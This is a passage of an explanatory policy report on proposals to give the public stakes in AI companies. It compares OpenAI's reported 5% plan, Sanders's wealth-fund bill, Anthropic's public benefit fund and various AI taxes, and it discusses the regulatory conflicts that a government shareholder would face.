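Sanders's bill names Anthropic among the supporters of an AI wealth fund, which overstates the company's position. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists such funds as one of nine kinds of policy that the company thought merited further study, and the company warned that the ideas did not necessarily represent its views.

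Anthropic (2026) published firmer proposals in its *Economic Policy Framework* in June. They depend on how many people lose their jobs:

- At about 5% unemployment, roughly the normal level, the government would give Americans investment accounts and insure workers against having to take lower-paid jobs.
- At about 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and retraining.
- Above any historical peak, it would need new taxes and lasting income support, possibly including a basic income or a wealth fund that owns stakes in AI.

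The investment accounts are closest to the 5% proposal. Anthropic wants to make Trump Accounts permanent and extend them first to young adults and workers whose jobs are threatened by AI, then to everyone of working age. People could withdraw money to retrain or move for work, and the accounts could receive shares in AI companies. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* calls this general approach universal basic capital, because people own the assets themselves instead of relying on a state fund.

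Anthropic concedes that the accounts would do little for people who lose their jobs soon, because investments need time to grow. At 7% a year, $1,000 takes about ten years to double.

Anthropic made these proposals in a signed public document, so the evidence for them is much better than for the 5% proposal. But it did not offer a specific stake in itself, and it is "not yet ready to advocate" specific policies for the most severe level of unemployment. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company instead committed $350 million to research and a fellowship programme. That is less than 1% of what a 5% stake in the company was worth at the time.

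The framework does list taxes that might become necessary if unemployment passed its historical peak, including a higher capital gains tax, broad consumption taxes and levies on AI use. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers.

### Taxes on AI use and automated labour

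A tax on AI use would bring in cash soonest. Governments could charge it on a company's AI revenue, on the computing power it uses, or on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If sales continued at that pace, a 10% tax on them would raise nearly $11 billion a year, or about $32 per American. A fund with 5% of both companies could pay each American about $18 a year at the companies' November values. The tax would also raise money while OpenAI was operating at a loss.

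Customers, including hospitals and schools that use AI well, would probably pay much of a tax on tokens through higher prices. A fixed charge per token could also become very large relative to the price as AI gets cheaper. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10 but doubles a price of $1.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Anthropic summarised in 2025, think the best tax depends on how far AI has developed. A tax on the tokens people buy may work while humans are still the economy's main consumers. If AI systems came to use most of the economy's resources, a tax on computing hardware might work better, although it would discourage investment.

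A tax on automated labour would instead replace revenue that governments lose when software takes over a job. Someone earning $50,000 a year brings in about $7,650 in federal payroll taxes, counting the employer's half, and software brings in none. OpenAI's April paper included such a tax, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). It is hard to decide who owes the tax. If a company dismisses 100 call centre workers and buys a chatbot, the chatbot has clearly replaced them, but a new competitor that used chatbots from the start would have dismissed nobody.

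### Taxes on profits and capital gains

The federal government already taxes AI companies' profits at 21%. If OpenAI one day made a taxable profit of $100 billion, it would owe $21 billion and have $79 billion left for its shareholders. A fund with 5% of the shares would be entitled to just under $4 billion of that. Raising the tax rate to 25% would bring in about the same amount extra, and would still leave it well below the 35% that applied until 2018. Matching Sanders's 50% stake would take a rate of about 60%.

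A company like OpenAI owes nothing under a tax on profits while it makes losses, and it can use those losses to cancel up to 80% of its taxable profit in later years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz make this one of their main arguments for a stock tax, and point out that Amazon and Uber also lost money for years while they grew.

A public fund could raise money from OpenAI shares before the company makes a profit, whereas a tax on profits would raise nothing until then. After the IPO, the fund could sell some of its shares to investors who expected large profits, and keep the money even if those profits never came.

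A capital gains tax falls on investors when they sell shares for more than they paid. The top federal rate is 23.8%, so an early employee who made $10 million would owe up to about $2.4 million. But an owner who never sells does not pay the tax, and heirs owe nothing on gains made before the owner's death. Much of the gain on OpenAI's shares would also go untaxed, because charities such as the OpenAI Foundation and foreign investors such as SoftBank generally do not owe the tax.

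### The Windfall Clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise that AI companies would sign to give away part of any exceptionally large profits. Companies would owe nothing on ordinary profits and a rising percentage once their profits became a noticeable part of the world economy.

In one illustration, a company would give 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so payments would begin at profits of about $120 billion. A company that made $500 billion in profit would give $3.8 billion, and one that made $2 trillion would give about $171 billion. The money was meant to benefit humanity as a whole. Shared equally among everyone alive, $171 billion would be about $21 each.

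A company gives up little by signing such a promise while huge profits seem unlikely, so the promise is easier to obtain than 5% of the shares. But the owners have more reason to escape it once those profits look likely. OpenAI adopted a similar rule in 2019, capping its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares instead.

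### How the options compare

| Option | Who pays | When money arrives | Compulsory? | State control | If AI profits never come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% proposal | The companies' owners | When the fund sells shares or receives dividends | No, as reported | Little, if the stake is passive | Shares lose value, but the fund keeps money from earlier sales |
| Sanders's bill | The companies' owners, again at each new share issue | As above, once Congress approves the spending | Yes | Half the votes, and board seats | As above, with ten times as much at stake |
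| Anthropic's capital accounts | Taxpayers, donors or AI companies, depending on the design | Mostly after years of growth | Not settled | Very little | Index funds lose less than AI shares |
| Tax on AI use | AI companies and their customers | Within months | Yes | No ownership | Continues while people buy AI |
| Tax on automated labour | Employers who automate | As software replaces workers | Yes | No ownership, but officials must define automation | Continues while employers automate |
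| Corporate tax | Mainly owners of profitable companies | After companies use up their past losses | Yes | No ownership | Raises nothing from AI developers |
| Capital gains tax | Investors who sell at a gain | When they sell | Yes | No ownership | Still collects from those who sold early |
| Windfall Clause | Companies with enormous profits | Only after those profits arrive | Once a company has signed | None | Raises nothing |

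The last column matters because AI could put many people out of work without making its developers rich. A tax on AI use or automated labour would still raise money then, while a fund holding developers' shares would have little to pay out. If a few developers instead made enormous profits, shares in them would be worth far more. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) describe the nature, timing and size of AI's economic effects as highly uncertain, which is a reason not to rely on developers' shares alone.

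## Would a government that owns shares regulate AI companies less strictly?

A 5% stake would probably make officials slightly more reluctant to restrict AI companies, although the government already has a much larger interest in those companies' profits through tax. The stake might also lead officials to protect the companies in the fund from smaller competitors. Both risks would be greatest if a department that also regulates AI, such as Commerce, held the shares.

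### The conflict between owning and regulating

If a public fund owned shares in AI companies, a decision that made the public safer could also reduce the fund's value. Suppose officials delay the release of a new OpenAI model by three months because they learn it can help attackers break into power stations. If investors expected the model to sell well, OpenAI's value falls, and a fund with 5% of the company bears 5% of the loss.

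Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, objected that the government would be "a shareholder and a regulator at the same time" (quoted in WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO*, 2026). Axios applied the objection to model releases, at a time when the White House was still holding back GPT-5.6. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thought a government that owned part of an AI company might also investigate it less aggressively, or hesitate to make it liable for harm its products cause.

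Electricity is another possible source of conflict of interest. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has been considering how much large users such as data centres should pay for the grid upgrades they need, and its proposal favours charging them the full cost. Latitude Media, an energy news site, points out that a government with AI shares would have a reason to keep that charge low. Other electricity customers could then pay more.

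Voters might also want weaker rules if their dividends depended on AI companies. The technology writer Ben Werdmuller made this argument in *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*. He found it perverse that people who had lost their jobs to AI would depend on the success of the companies responsible.

Supporters of public ownership see shares as a way to control companies. In a passage quoted by Avi-Yonah (2026), Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that their stock tax would give the public a greater voice in the companies' decisions. With a passive stake, the public would give up most of that voice, but the government would still have a financial conflict of interest in regulating the companies.

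Owning shares could also make the government more demanding, though not necessarily about safety. In the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*, Adam Thierer warned that ownership would give politicians more leverage over what AI models produce. An administration could be lenient about dangerous capabilities while pressing a company to change its chatbot's political answers.

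### How much would a 5% stake add to what taxes already take?

The federal government already benefits from AI companies' profits, which it taxes at 21%. The table compares that tax revenue with a public fund's claim on after-tax profits.

| On $100 of taxable profit | No stake | 5% stake | Sanders's 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax | $21 | $21 | $21 |
| Fund's claim on the rest | $0 | $3.95 | $39.50 |
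| Total public interest | $21 | $24.95 | $60.50 |

A 5% stake would therefore increase the government's share of each dollar of profit by less than a fifth. The government already regulates many companies while collecting $21 of every $100 they make in profit, so another $3.95 seems unlikely to change its behaviour much. Sanders's plan would nearly triple the government's share, which makes the objection much more serious for his bill.

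This comparison is less reassuring for a company that loses money. OpenAI has no profits and pays little corporate tax, so a rule that hurts its business costs the Treasury almost nothing this year. But once OpenAI's shares trade on an exchange, their price can fall within minutes of an announcement. At the November valuation of $1.25 trillion, an order that cut the price by 10% would cost a fund with a 5% stake $6.25 billion.

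The government would also lose future tax revenue. If the price fell because investors expected lower profits, and OpenAI eventually paid the full 21% rate, the lost tax would be worth about $33 billion today, more than five times the fund's loss. But the tax loss would be spread over many years and probably nobody would calculate it, while the fund's loss would be in the news the next morning. The stake could therefore have more political influence than its size suggests.

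How hard voters pushed for lighter regulation would depend on how they received the money. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would reduce a national fund's yearly payment from about $7 per person to $6.30, which few people would notice. If Trump Accounts instead held 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, each child would have about $5,500 in AI shares. A 10% fall in all four share prices would reduce that by $550, and parents could see the loss in the account.

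A $6.25 billion loss shouldn't sway an official who expects a model to do far more damage than that. The loss is more likely to matter when the danger is uncertain, as it often is with a new AI model. The official can then be fairly sure that delaying the release will lower the share price, but can't be sure that allowing it will cause harm.

### What officials did for Intel

The government's stake in Intel gives some evidence of how this administration behaves as a part-owner. Before the August 2025 deal, Lutnick said that the government did not intend to meddle in Intel's business and that holding non-voting shares would prevent it from doing so, according to Fortune (2025). Bessent said the investment was not meant to force American companies to buy Intel's chips, according to the business news site CTech.

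That same month, Apple's Tim Cook was in Washington to lobby against a proposed 100% tariff on imported semiconductors. Trump and Lutnick urged him in meetings to have Intel make some of Apple's chips, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026). That article summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 10 July 2026, *The White House Made Fixing Intel Its Pet Project*.

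Apple got its tariff exemption after promising to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States. No public evidence shows that the exemption also depended on using Intel. But the officials who pitched Intel to Tim Cook could sharply raise Apple's costs.

It is hard to attribute this pressure to the stake, because officials may have begun promoting Intel before the government owned any of it. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site that also summarised the Journal's article, places the Apple talks in the same period as the government's purchase. Officials said they wanted more chips made in the United States instead of Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, and they could have wanted that without owning shares.

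The stake did become part of the sales pitch later. At one meeting, Trump praised Intel and boasted that its shares had earned the government "tens of billions of dollars", according to the Journal, as cited by the technology site Wccftech. The meeting can't have been in August 2025, because the stake had not yet gained that much. Trump also announced an agreement between Apple and Intel himself, which surprised Intel's executives, according to a person familiar with the matter (Semafor's *Intel, Apple were in talks for months about chip deal*).

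Lutnick's reported calls to Musk and other technology leaders fit the same pattern. In April 2026, Musk's SpaceX announced that Intel would join its Terafab chipmaking project, though this doesn't prove that a call from Lutnick led to the deal.

Officials also follow Intel's business more closely than a passive shareholder usually would. According to Wallstreetcn, Lip-Bu Tan visits Washington about once a month and regularly updates Lutnick on Intel's customers by phone. Intel's finance chief briefs a senior Commerce official every quarter. The government's contract doesn't entitle it to these briefings, but Intel has good reasons to keep such a powerful shareholder happy.

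These accounts are evidence that officials promoted Intel, but none describes lenient regulation, such as a regulator dropping a case against the company or relaxing a safety rule for it. If officials treated OpenAI the same way, they might encourage federal contractors to use ChatGPT or bring up ChatGPT in unrelated negotiations. They would have less reason to do so, because Intel was struggling and the government wanted an alternative to Taiwanese factories, whereas OpenAI has several strong American competitors.

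### How regulators treat publicly owned bodies

Research on environmental law gives more direct evidence about leniency. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public bodies with private companies under the same two federal laws. They studied more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). They also studied more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

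| Public facilities compared with private ones | Power plants and hospitals | Water utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 9% more likely to be out of compliance; 20% more likely to commit a high-priority violation | 14% more health violations; 29% more likely to commit a monitoring violation |
| Penalties for violators | 1% less likely to receive a punitive sanction; 20% less likely to be fined | 3% less likely to face formal enforcement |

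The public facilities broke the rules more often, and regulators punished them somewhat less. The difference was considerable for fines but small for sanctions and formal enforcement.

Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, attribute these differences mainly to politics. A private company can often pass the cost of cleaner equipment on to its customers, while a public utility first needs political support for higher bills. Regulators also have weaker threats against public bodies, because a fine punishes the same public they are trying to protect, and they can't realistically close a town's only water supplier.

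Most of this would not apply to a company with a 5% public shareholder. OpenAI would still have private investors who wanted profits, and it could raise its prices without asking voters. If the government fined it $100 million, the Treasury would receive the whole fine and the fund would bear only about $5 million of the cost.

The federal government also doesn't own the local utilities in the study, so it had no investment in them to protect. Their lighter treatment more likely came from sympathy and political pressure than from a wish for profit. OpenAI might benefit from similar sympathy if officials saw it as a public project, but a national champion can get that treatment without giving the government shares.

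European telephone companies offer a closer comparison because many had both public and private owners. New competitors had to pay the established company to connect calls to its network, and regulators controlled the price. Across the European Union, competitors paid more where the government had a large investment in the established company. This suggests that governments influenced regulation in favour of companies they owned. The effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent of the government.

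These price decisions resemble decisions about who pays for a data centre's grid connection, since both can move money from competitors or customers to a company the government partly owns. But many of the telephone companies were former state monopolies, and governments often held far more than 5% of them, so a 5% stake would presumably have a smaller effect.

### Tobacco, oil and Google

Governments sometimes restrict industries that bring them a lot of money. Werdmuller gives two examples that weaken his own argument. The United Kingdom collects substantial taxes on fossil fuels but has promoted electric cars, and governments tax cigarettes while tightly controlling them.

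The cigarette example is only partly reassuring, because a cigarette tax itself discourages smoking by raising the price, while owning shares in a tobacco company does not. Japanese law requires the government to own more than a third of Japan Tobacco, and the finance ministry both holds the shares and oversees the industry. Japan did not restrict smoking in restaurants nationwide until 2020, and it exempted many small ones. Tobacco farmers and smokers also opposed tighter rules, so the shareholding is only part of the explanation.

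Both of Werdmuller's examples also involve harms that scientists had documented for decades. Officials could point to lung cancer deaths when they restricted cigarettes. An official who delays an AI model may have to justify the decision with test results and a prediction, which makes it easier for financial interests to influence the outcome.

Norway is a common example on the other side. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy, and that its wealth fund's oil shares have not made those companies greener. (Nathan Sanders is a data scientist, not the senator.) Sanders and Schneier expect the managers of an AI fund to support chip sales as eagerly as private investors do.

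However, Norway's government gets its oil revenue mainly from very high petroleum taxes and direct ownership of oil fields and the energy company Equinor. These give it a far larger interest in oil than a 5% stake would give the United States in AI. Oil revenue also hasn't prevented every climate policy, since Norway has used tax breaks to make almost all new cars electric.

Norway's wealth fund avoids much of the conflict between owning and regulating because it invests only abroad. It manages more than $2 trillion and owns over 2% of all European shares (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Other countries regulate most of the companies it invests in. An American AI fund could not copy this rule, because the companies in the 5% proposal are American.

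Google is a more encouraging example from the United States. Millions of Americans already own small stakes in its parent company, Alphabet, through retirement savings, and the government taxes its profits. Even so, the Justice Department sued Google in 2020 over its dominance in search and won in 2024. But those stakes were not held in a government fund with the president's name attached, and a fall in Alphabet's share price did not reduce a public dividend.

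### Favouring OpenAI or favouring the largest companies

The 5% proposal would reduce one kind of favouritism if every leading company joined. Suppose a federal contract moves $10 billion of market value from Anthropic to OpenAI. A fund that owned 5% of OpenAI alone would gain $500 million, so the government would have a reason to prefer OpenAI. If the fund owned 5% of both companies, it would gain nothing from the move.

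A stake in OpenAI alone would therefore be much harder to defend. David Sherman of io.net, a decentralised cloud network, told Axios that it would give one company "a government stamp of approval". Sherman's business has an interest in the matter, but a customer choosing between similar AI models might well see a stake that way.

Equal stakes would still give the government a financial reason to favour the companies in the fund over everyone else. If a start-up offered a cheaper model and took $100 billion of value from the established developers, the fund would lose $5 billion even though customers were better off. The same could happen with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers may make little money from them directly, so shares in those developers might not make up the fund's loss.

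The government could protect the established companies with a rule that looks neutral. For instance, OpenAI and Google might be able to afford an expensive licensing test for every new model, while a company with 20 employees might not. By limiting competition, stricter regulation can increase the value of a public stake, which the simple form of the objection overlooks. Such a test might also be a sensible safety measure, so the government's motive would be hard to judge.

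In the Cato Institute article *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) also worry that public stakes would make it harder for new companies to compete. They compare AI in 2026 with the internet in 1996, when nobody knew which companies would last. Zuckerman suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may also want protection from Chinese competition.

According to the American Action Forum, stakes in the leading AI companies would be the federal government's first in an industry's most dominant firms. General Motors and AIG also led their industries, but they were close to collapse when the government took stakes in them. Strong companies need less public help, and favouring them could harm competition more than favouring struggling ones.

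Equal stakes could also weaken competition among the large companies. If OpenAI and Google cut their prices to win customers from each other, both might become less valuable, and a fund that owned part of each would lose on both. Economists disagree about how much shared ownership reduces competition in practice. A passive fund could not tell the companies to raise prices, but the government could become less interested in challenging a merger between them.

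### Which safeguards would help?

Non-voting shares would stop officials from using votes to control a company, but the financial conflict would remain because these shares lose value when ordinary shares do. The Intel deal also shows that officials can influence a company through phone calls and their power over its business, so a ban on voting would need to come with limits on private contact between officials and the company.

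Independent trustees would help more. Kalash recommends a separate fund, outside any ministry that regulates or buys AI. He would have the fund either take no board seats or give them to independent people with a narrow financial duty. That duty would discourage political meddling, but it could lead trustees to oppose rules that reduced the fund's value. The law should therefore bar the trustees from lobbying on AI regulation. They would also need fixed terms and protection from dismissal, or the president could replace anyone who resisted pressure. Hillman suggested on the July podcast that a fund could be "somewhat insulated from politics" but added that this might be "too much to ask" (Patterson and Mallaby).

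The regulator also needs protection, because evidence from European telephone companies suggests that an independent regulator can reduce the effect of public ownership. The Commerce Department tests AI models, can impose export controls on them and manages the government's Intel stake. If it also held OpenAI's shares, the same department would be regulating the company and managing the government's investment in it. Giving the shares to the Treasury instead would help only partly, because both secretaries answer to the president and Trump's June order gave the Treasury a role in model testing.

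Publishing the rules would make favouritism easier to detect. The White House has kept its August testing framework secret, so outsiders couldn't compare how long it delays models made by companies in a fund with how long it delays other companies' models. The government could publish the length of each review and the general reason for any delay without revealing classified tests.

Some other enforcers would have no stake. State attorneys general could still sue OpenAI, and the European Union could still fine it. Their independence would matter less if Congress overrode state AI laws or the administration pressed Europe to relax its rules, so a law creating the fund could state that it does not limit state enforcement.

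Kalash would also write equal treatment into the terms of any stake. The companies would get no exemption from competition, liability or safety law, no preference in government contracts and no automatic rescue. Agencies would buy AI through open tenders and keep records that auditors could check. These rules would be easier to enforce than a general promise of neutrality, because a losing bidder could point to a particular contract that broke them.

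Giving the shares directly to citizens would remove those shares from the government's accounts and prevent officials from using a fund to influence the companies. People who were free to sell could reduce their financial dependence on AI. But voters would have a more visible interest in high share prices, especially if they had to keep the shares for years, as children would in Trump Accounts.

The fund could better reduce the conflict by gradually selling its AI shares and buying a broad mix of investments, much as OpenAI suggested in April. A rule that hurt AI developers but helped hospitals or banks might then leave the fund no worse off. The conflict would be strongest in the early years, when the fund had not yet sold many AI shares and the government was writing many of its first AI rules.

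The government could tax AI instead of owning shares. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes using some of the revenue from an AI tax to pay for AI oversight. That could give regulators the staff to test models properly, though Congress would need to keep their budget from shrinking whenever they restricted sales.

Sanders and Schneier prefer to combine taxes with an "AI Public Option", models that public institutions build and run. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss public model that is more transparent than the leading commercial models but much less capable. A public model could pressure private companies to behave better without giving the government a share of their profits. But it would create a different conflict of interest, because the government would be regulating its own competitors.

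## Have the other companies and the government taken up the offer?

No other AI company appears to have agreed to the 5% proposal by early December 2026. In October, Anthropic set aside 5% of its shares for the public benefit, but it put them in its own fund. The other companies may still be open to the idea, though each has a financial reason to let its competitors give first.

### Anthropic's position in July

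Hours after the Financial Times published its story on 2 July, a source familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a government stake. Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond. Neither Anthropic nor the administration denied such discussions on the record, although The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*.

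The source's account fits what a person familiar with Anthropic's government contacts told the Washington Examiner in June. That person said the company talked to the administration regularly, including about Trump's order on model testing, but had not had "any conversations around equity". The two sources could be the same person. Their statements cover only the period up to 2 July and leave open whether Anthropic would have given shares if asked.

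Anthropic had a worse relationship with the government than OpenAI did. It faced the export controls in June and a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described the dispute as unresolved in June, and it was still in court in October. Giving the government shares might have improved relations, but it could also have looked like a payment to end the dispute.

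### Anthropic's own 5% fund

In *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It suggested that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", and gave AI's effect on workers as an example of a problem the fund could address.

The percentage matches OpenAI's, but the arrangements have little else in common:

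| | 5% proposal | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the shares | A national fund, with rules nobody has reported | Anthropic's board, for now |
| Who benefits | Americans, through payments | Whoever the board chooses |
| Later contributions | None reported | Up to 2% more each time the share price rises by half, if the board agrees |
| Main evidence | Anonymous sources | A signed announcement and an IPO filing |

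Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it has only moved the shares into its own subsidiary. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), an explainer built with Anthropic's model Claude, quotes the IPO filing, under which Anthropic's board "will determine the allocations and distributions" until it approves a governance structure. Other shareholders bear no real cost until the fund sells the shares or gives them away. Under the 5% proposal, they would bear it as soon as a public fund received new shares.

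The fund holds about 847 million shares, worth about $102 billion in early December, when Anthropic was trading 45% above its $83 IPO price. OpenAI's 5% was worth $62.5 billion at its November valuation.

Anthropic's board may add more shares to the fund once the closing price has been above $124.50 on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. In early December the price was slightly below that and the shares had been trading for only about two weeks, so the board can't add more before spring 2027. Token Runner calculates that three additions would raise the fund's stake to about 11% of the company, but the share price would first have to reach about $280, more than twice its early December level.

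Anthropic could use this fund to join the 5% proposal, because its filing allows the fund to donate shares to a third party. It could also argue that it has already set aside 5% and shouldn't have to give another 5% to the government.

### How much influence would a stake in Anthropic bring?

The government would get almost no formal control over Anthropic from a 5% stake. Under the structure set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the shares with a claim on the company's value carry less than half of the general vote:

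| Class | Who holds it | Claim on the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
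| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trust's members choose their own successors. Anthropic warned investors that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

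Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic after the IPO and Google 13.4%, much more than the 5% the government would own. Both outside investors hold Class N shares, which have no general vote. A public fund could take Class N shares too.

If the fund took Class A shares instead, it would have some votes. Suppose 30% of Anthropic's shares carry no vote. A fund with 5% of all the shares would then own about 7% of Class A and have about 3.6% of the general vote. The founders could still outvote everyone else combined.

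The fund's votes would matter more if the founders disagreed. When most of them cannot agree how to vote, the votes from their special share are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes, so the fund's 3.6% would in effect become 7%. The special share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. Even then, the trust would still elect four of the seven directors.

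Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees support them. They would not need a public fund's support to do so.

Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights beyond those that come with their shares, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing. Similarly, the government's power to restrict exports gives it far more influence over Anthropic than 5% of the shares would.

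A public fund would also have to sell shares if it wanted to pay Americans soon. Mowshowitz titled one section of his commentary on the filing "There Will Be No Dividends".

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

OpenAI reportedly expected Google and Meta to contribute, but The Next Web pointed out that being named in the plan does not mean they have agreed to join. Its article includes no comment from either company. Musk's xAI declined to comment to the Washington Examiner in June, before the 5% figure became public.

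One person in the AI industry said more directly, "we don't endorse the business model", and suspected that OpenAI wanted government support so that it wouldn't "go belly up". The newspaper did not name the person's company, so the remark can't be treated as any particular company's position.

Google owns part of Anthropic and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so each would also lose money on paper if the company it invested in issued new shares to the government. Google's stake was worth about $174 billion at Anthropic's first-day valuation of $1.3 trillion. If Anthropic issued new shares to give the government 5%, Google would lose about $8.7 billion, even if it gave none of its own shares.

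### Why 5% is a different burden for Alphabet

OpenAI's whole business is AI, so giving away 5% of the company means giving away 5% of its AI business. Alphabet has other large businesses, so a 5% stake in it would be worth a higher percentage of its AI business. If AI made up a quarter of Alphabet's $3.6 trillion value, that percentage would be 20%. The table shows how the percentage changes with AI's share of Alphabet's value, which outsiders can only guess.

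| AI's part of Alphabet's value | Value of the AI business | 5% of all Alphabet, as a percentage of the AI business | Gift if only the AI business counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $360 billion | 50% | $18 billion |
| 25% | $900 billion | 20% | $45 billion |
| 50% | $1,800 billion | 10% | $90 billion |
| 100% | $3,600 billion | 5% | $180 billion |

In the first row, the supposedly modest 5% gift costs Alphabet as much as Sanders's 50% tax on its AI business would.

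Alphabet would also find it harder to recover the cost through goodwill. If AI made up a quarter of Alphabet's value and the goodwill helped only that quarter, the AI business would have to become about 21% more valuable to offset the cost, compared with about 5.3% for OpenAI.

Alphabet could give a stake in its AI work alone, but OpenAI's owners might object because they would give up 5% of their company while Alphabet's shareholders would give up only 1.25% of theirs. Somebody would also have to value an AI business that shares chips, data centres and staff with the rest of Alphabet. Alphabet could make that business look less valuable by charging it more for computing.

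### Why each company might wait for the others

Even a company that likes the plan may prefer that its rivals give shares and it does not. Suppose there are four AI companies worth $1,000 billion each, so a 5% gift costs each of them $50 billion. Suppose also that every gift makes voters and politicians friendlier to AI, which adds $20 billion to the value of all four companies. These numbers are invented, but they show the difficulty:

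| What the other three do | This company gives | This company does not give |
|---|---|---|
| All three give | Gains $30 billion | Gains $60 billion |
| None gives | Loses $30 billion | Gains nothing |

The company is $30 billion better off if it keeps its shares, whatever the others do. If all four companies reason this way, none of them gives, and each misses out on the $30 billion it would have gained if all four had given. Economists call this a free-rider problem.

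OpenAI could try to solve this problem by proposing that no company has to give anything until all four have signed. A company that refused would then end the plan, so it would be choosing between a gain of $30 billion and nothing. But any company could block the plan or demand special terms for joining, and Alphabet might well do so because its costs are different. If the plan needed only three of the four companies, each would hope to be the one that didn't sign.

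A conditional offer could also earn OpenAI some goodwill, and the company would owe nothing while its competitors held out.

The government could instead penalise companies that refused. A former Trump aide told the Washington Examiner that AI executives have "got to play ball or he can just turn off the money". If officials gave contracts or faster approvals only to donors, each company would have its own reason to give. But shareholders could then argue that the government had forced the gift, as the Intel lawsuit alleges, and safety decisions could depend on who had donated.

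A law would be the most reliable way to get every company to take part, since none could hold out while its competitors contributed. It would also make the 5% proposal a smaller version of Sanders's tax, and the companies could challenge either one in court on similar grounds.

### The White House lunch in September

The Washington Examiner reported on 9 June that nobody had scheduled the meeting on public stakes that Trump had promised for that week. The former aide called Trump's remarks an "opening move" and predicted that the meeting would happen eventually.

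Trump hosted AI executives for lunch on 29 September. The guests included Amodei, Brockman, Musk and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Kinnard's *'We can't stifle it'* (2026). Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, were also on the guest list in BNN Bloomberg's *Trump to host Zuckerberg, Anthropic’s Amodei, and other AI titans Tuesday* (2026).

This was probably not the meeting Trump had promised in June, because it was expected to cover different subjects. *트럼프, AI 수장들과 회동⋯'속도조절론' 머리 맞댄다* (정, 2026), a preview on a Korean news site, listed AI's risks, regulation and competition with China. OpenAI and Anthropic had called for more control over the pace of development, Meta was wary of stricter rules, and Trump and Johnson opposed slowing down. The preview did not mention public stakes, though someone could still have raised them at the lunch. Trump said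 that day that AI leaders "have to self-police".

Altman and Amodei had other chances to discuss the idea with Trump that week. Altman attended a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September, and Amodei had dinner with Trump at the White House on 27 September. The dinners don't show that either man talked about shares.

The administration's plans were still unsettled in the summer. Bessent and Lutnick reportedly preferred different designs in late June, and the Congressional Research Service wrote in July that the White House had published no details. Officials kept taking stakes in other companies through October, so they were still interested in public shareholdings generally.

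### Congress and voters after the November election

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027, so Trump would need Democratic votes for a national fund. Democrats might accept public ownership in principle but refuse to let Trump's appointees manage the shares. They could ask for independent trustees, a larger stake or guaranteed payments in return for their support.

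The election gives Sanders's bill only limited help. Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and his bill is not the party's agreed policy. It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. A new version would have to start in the House, because the Constitution requires tax bills to begin there. It would then need 60 votes in the Senate, or a simple majority under the special procedure for budget bills. Overriding a veto from Trump would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. The new Congress is more likely to hold hearings on the idea than to enact a 50% tax while Trump is president.

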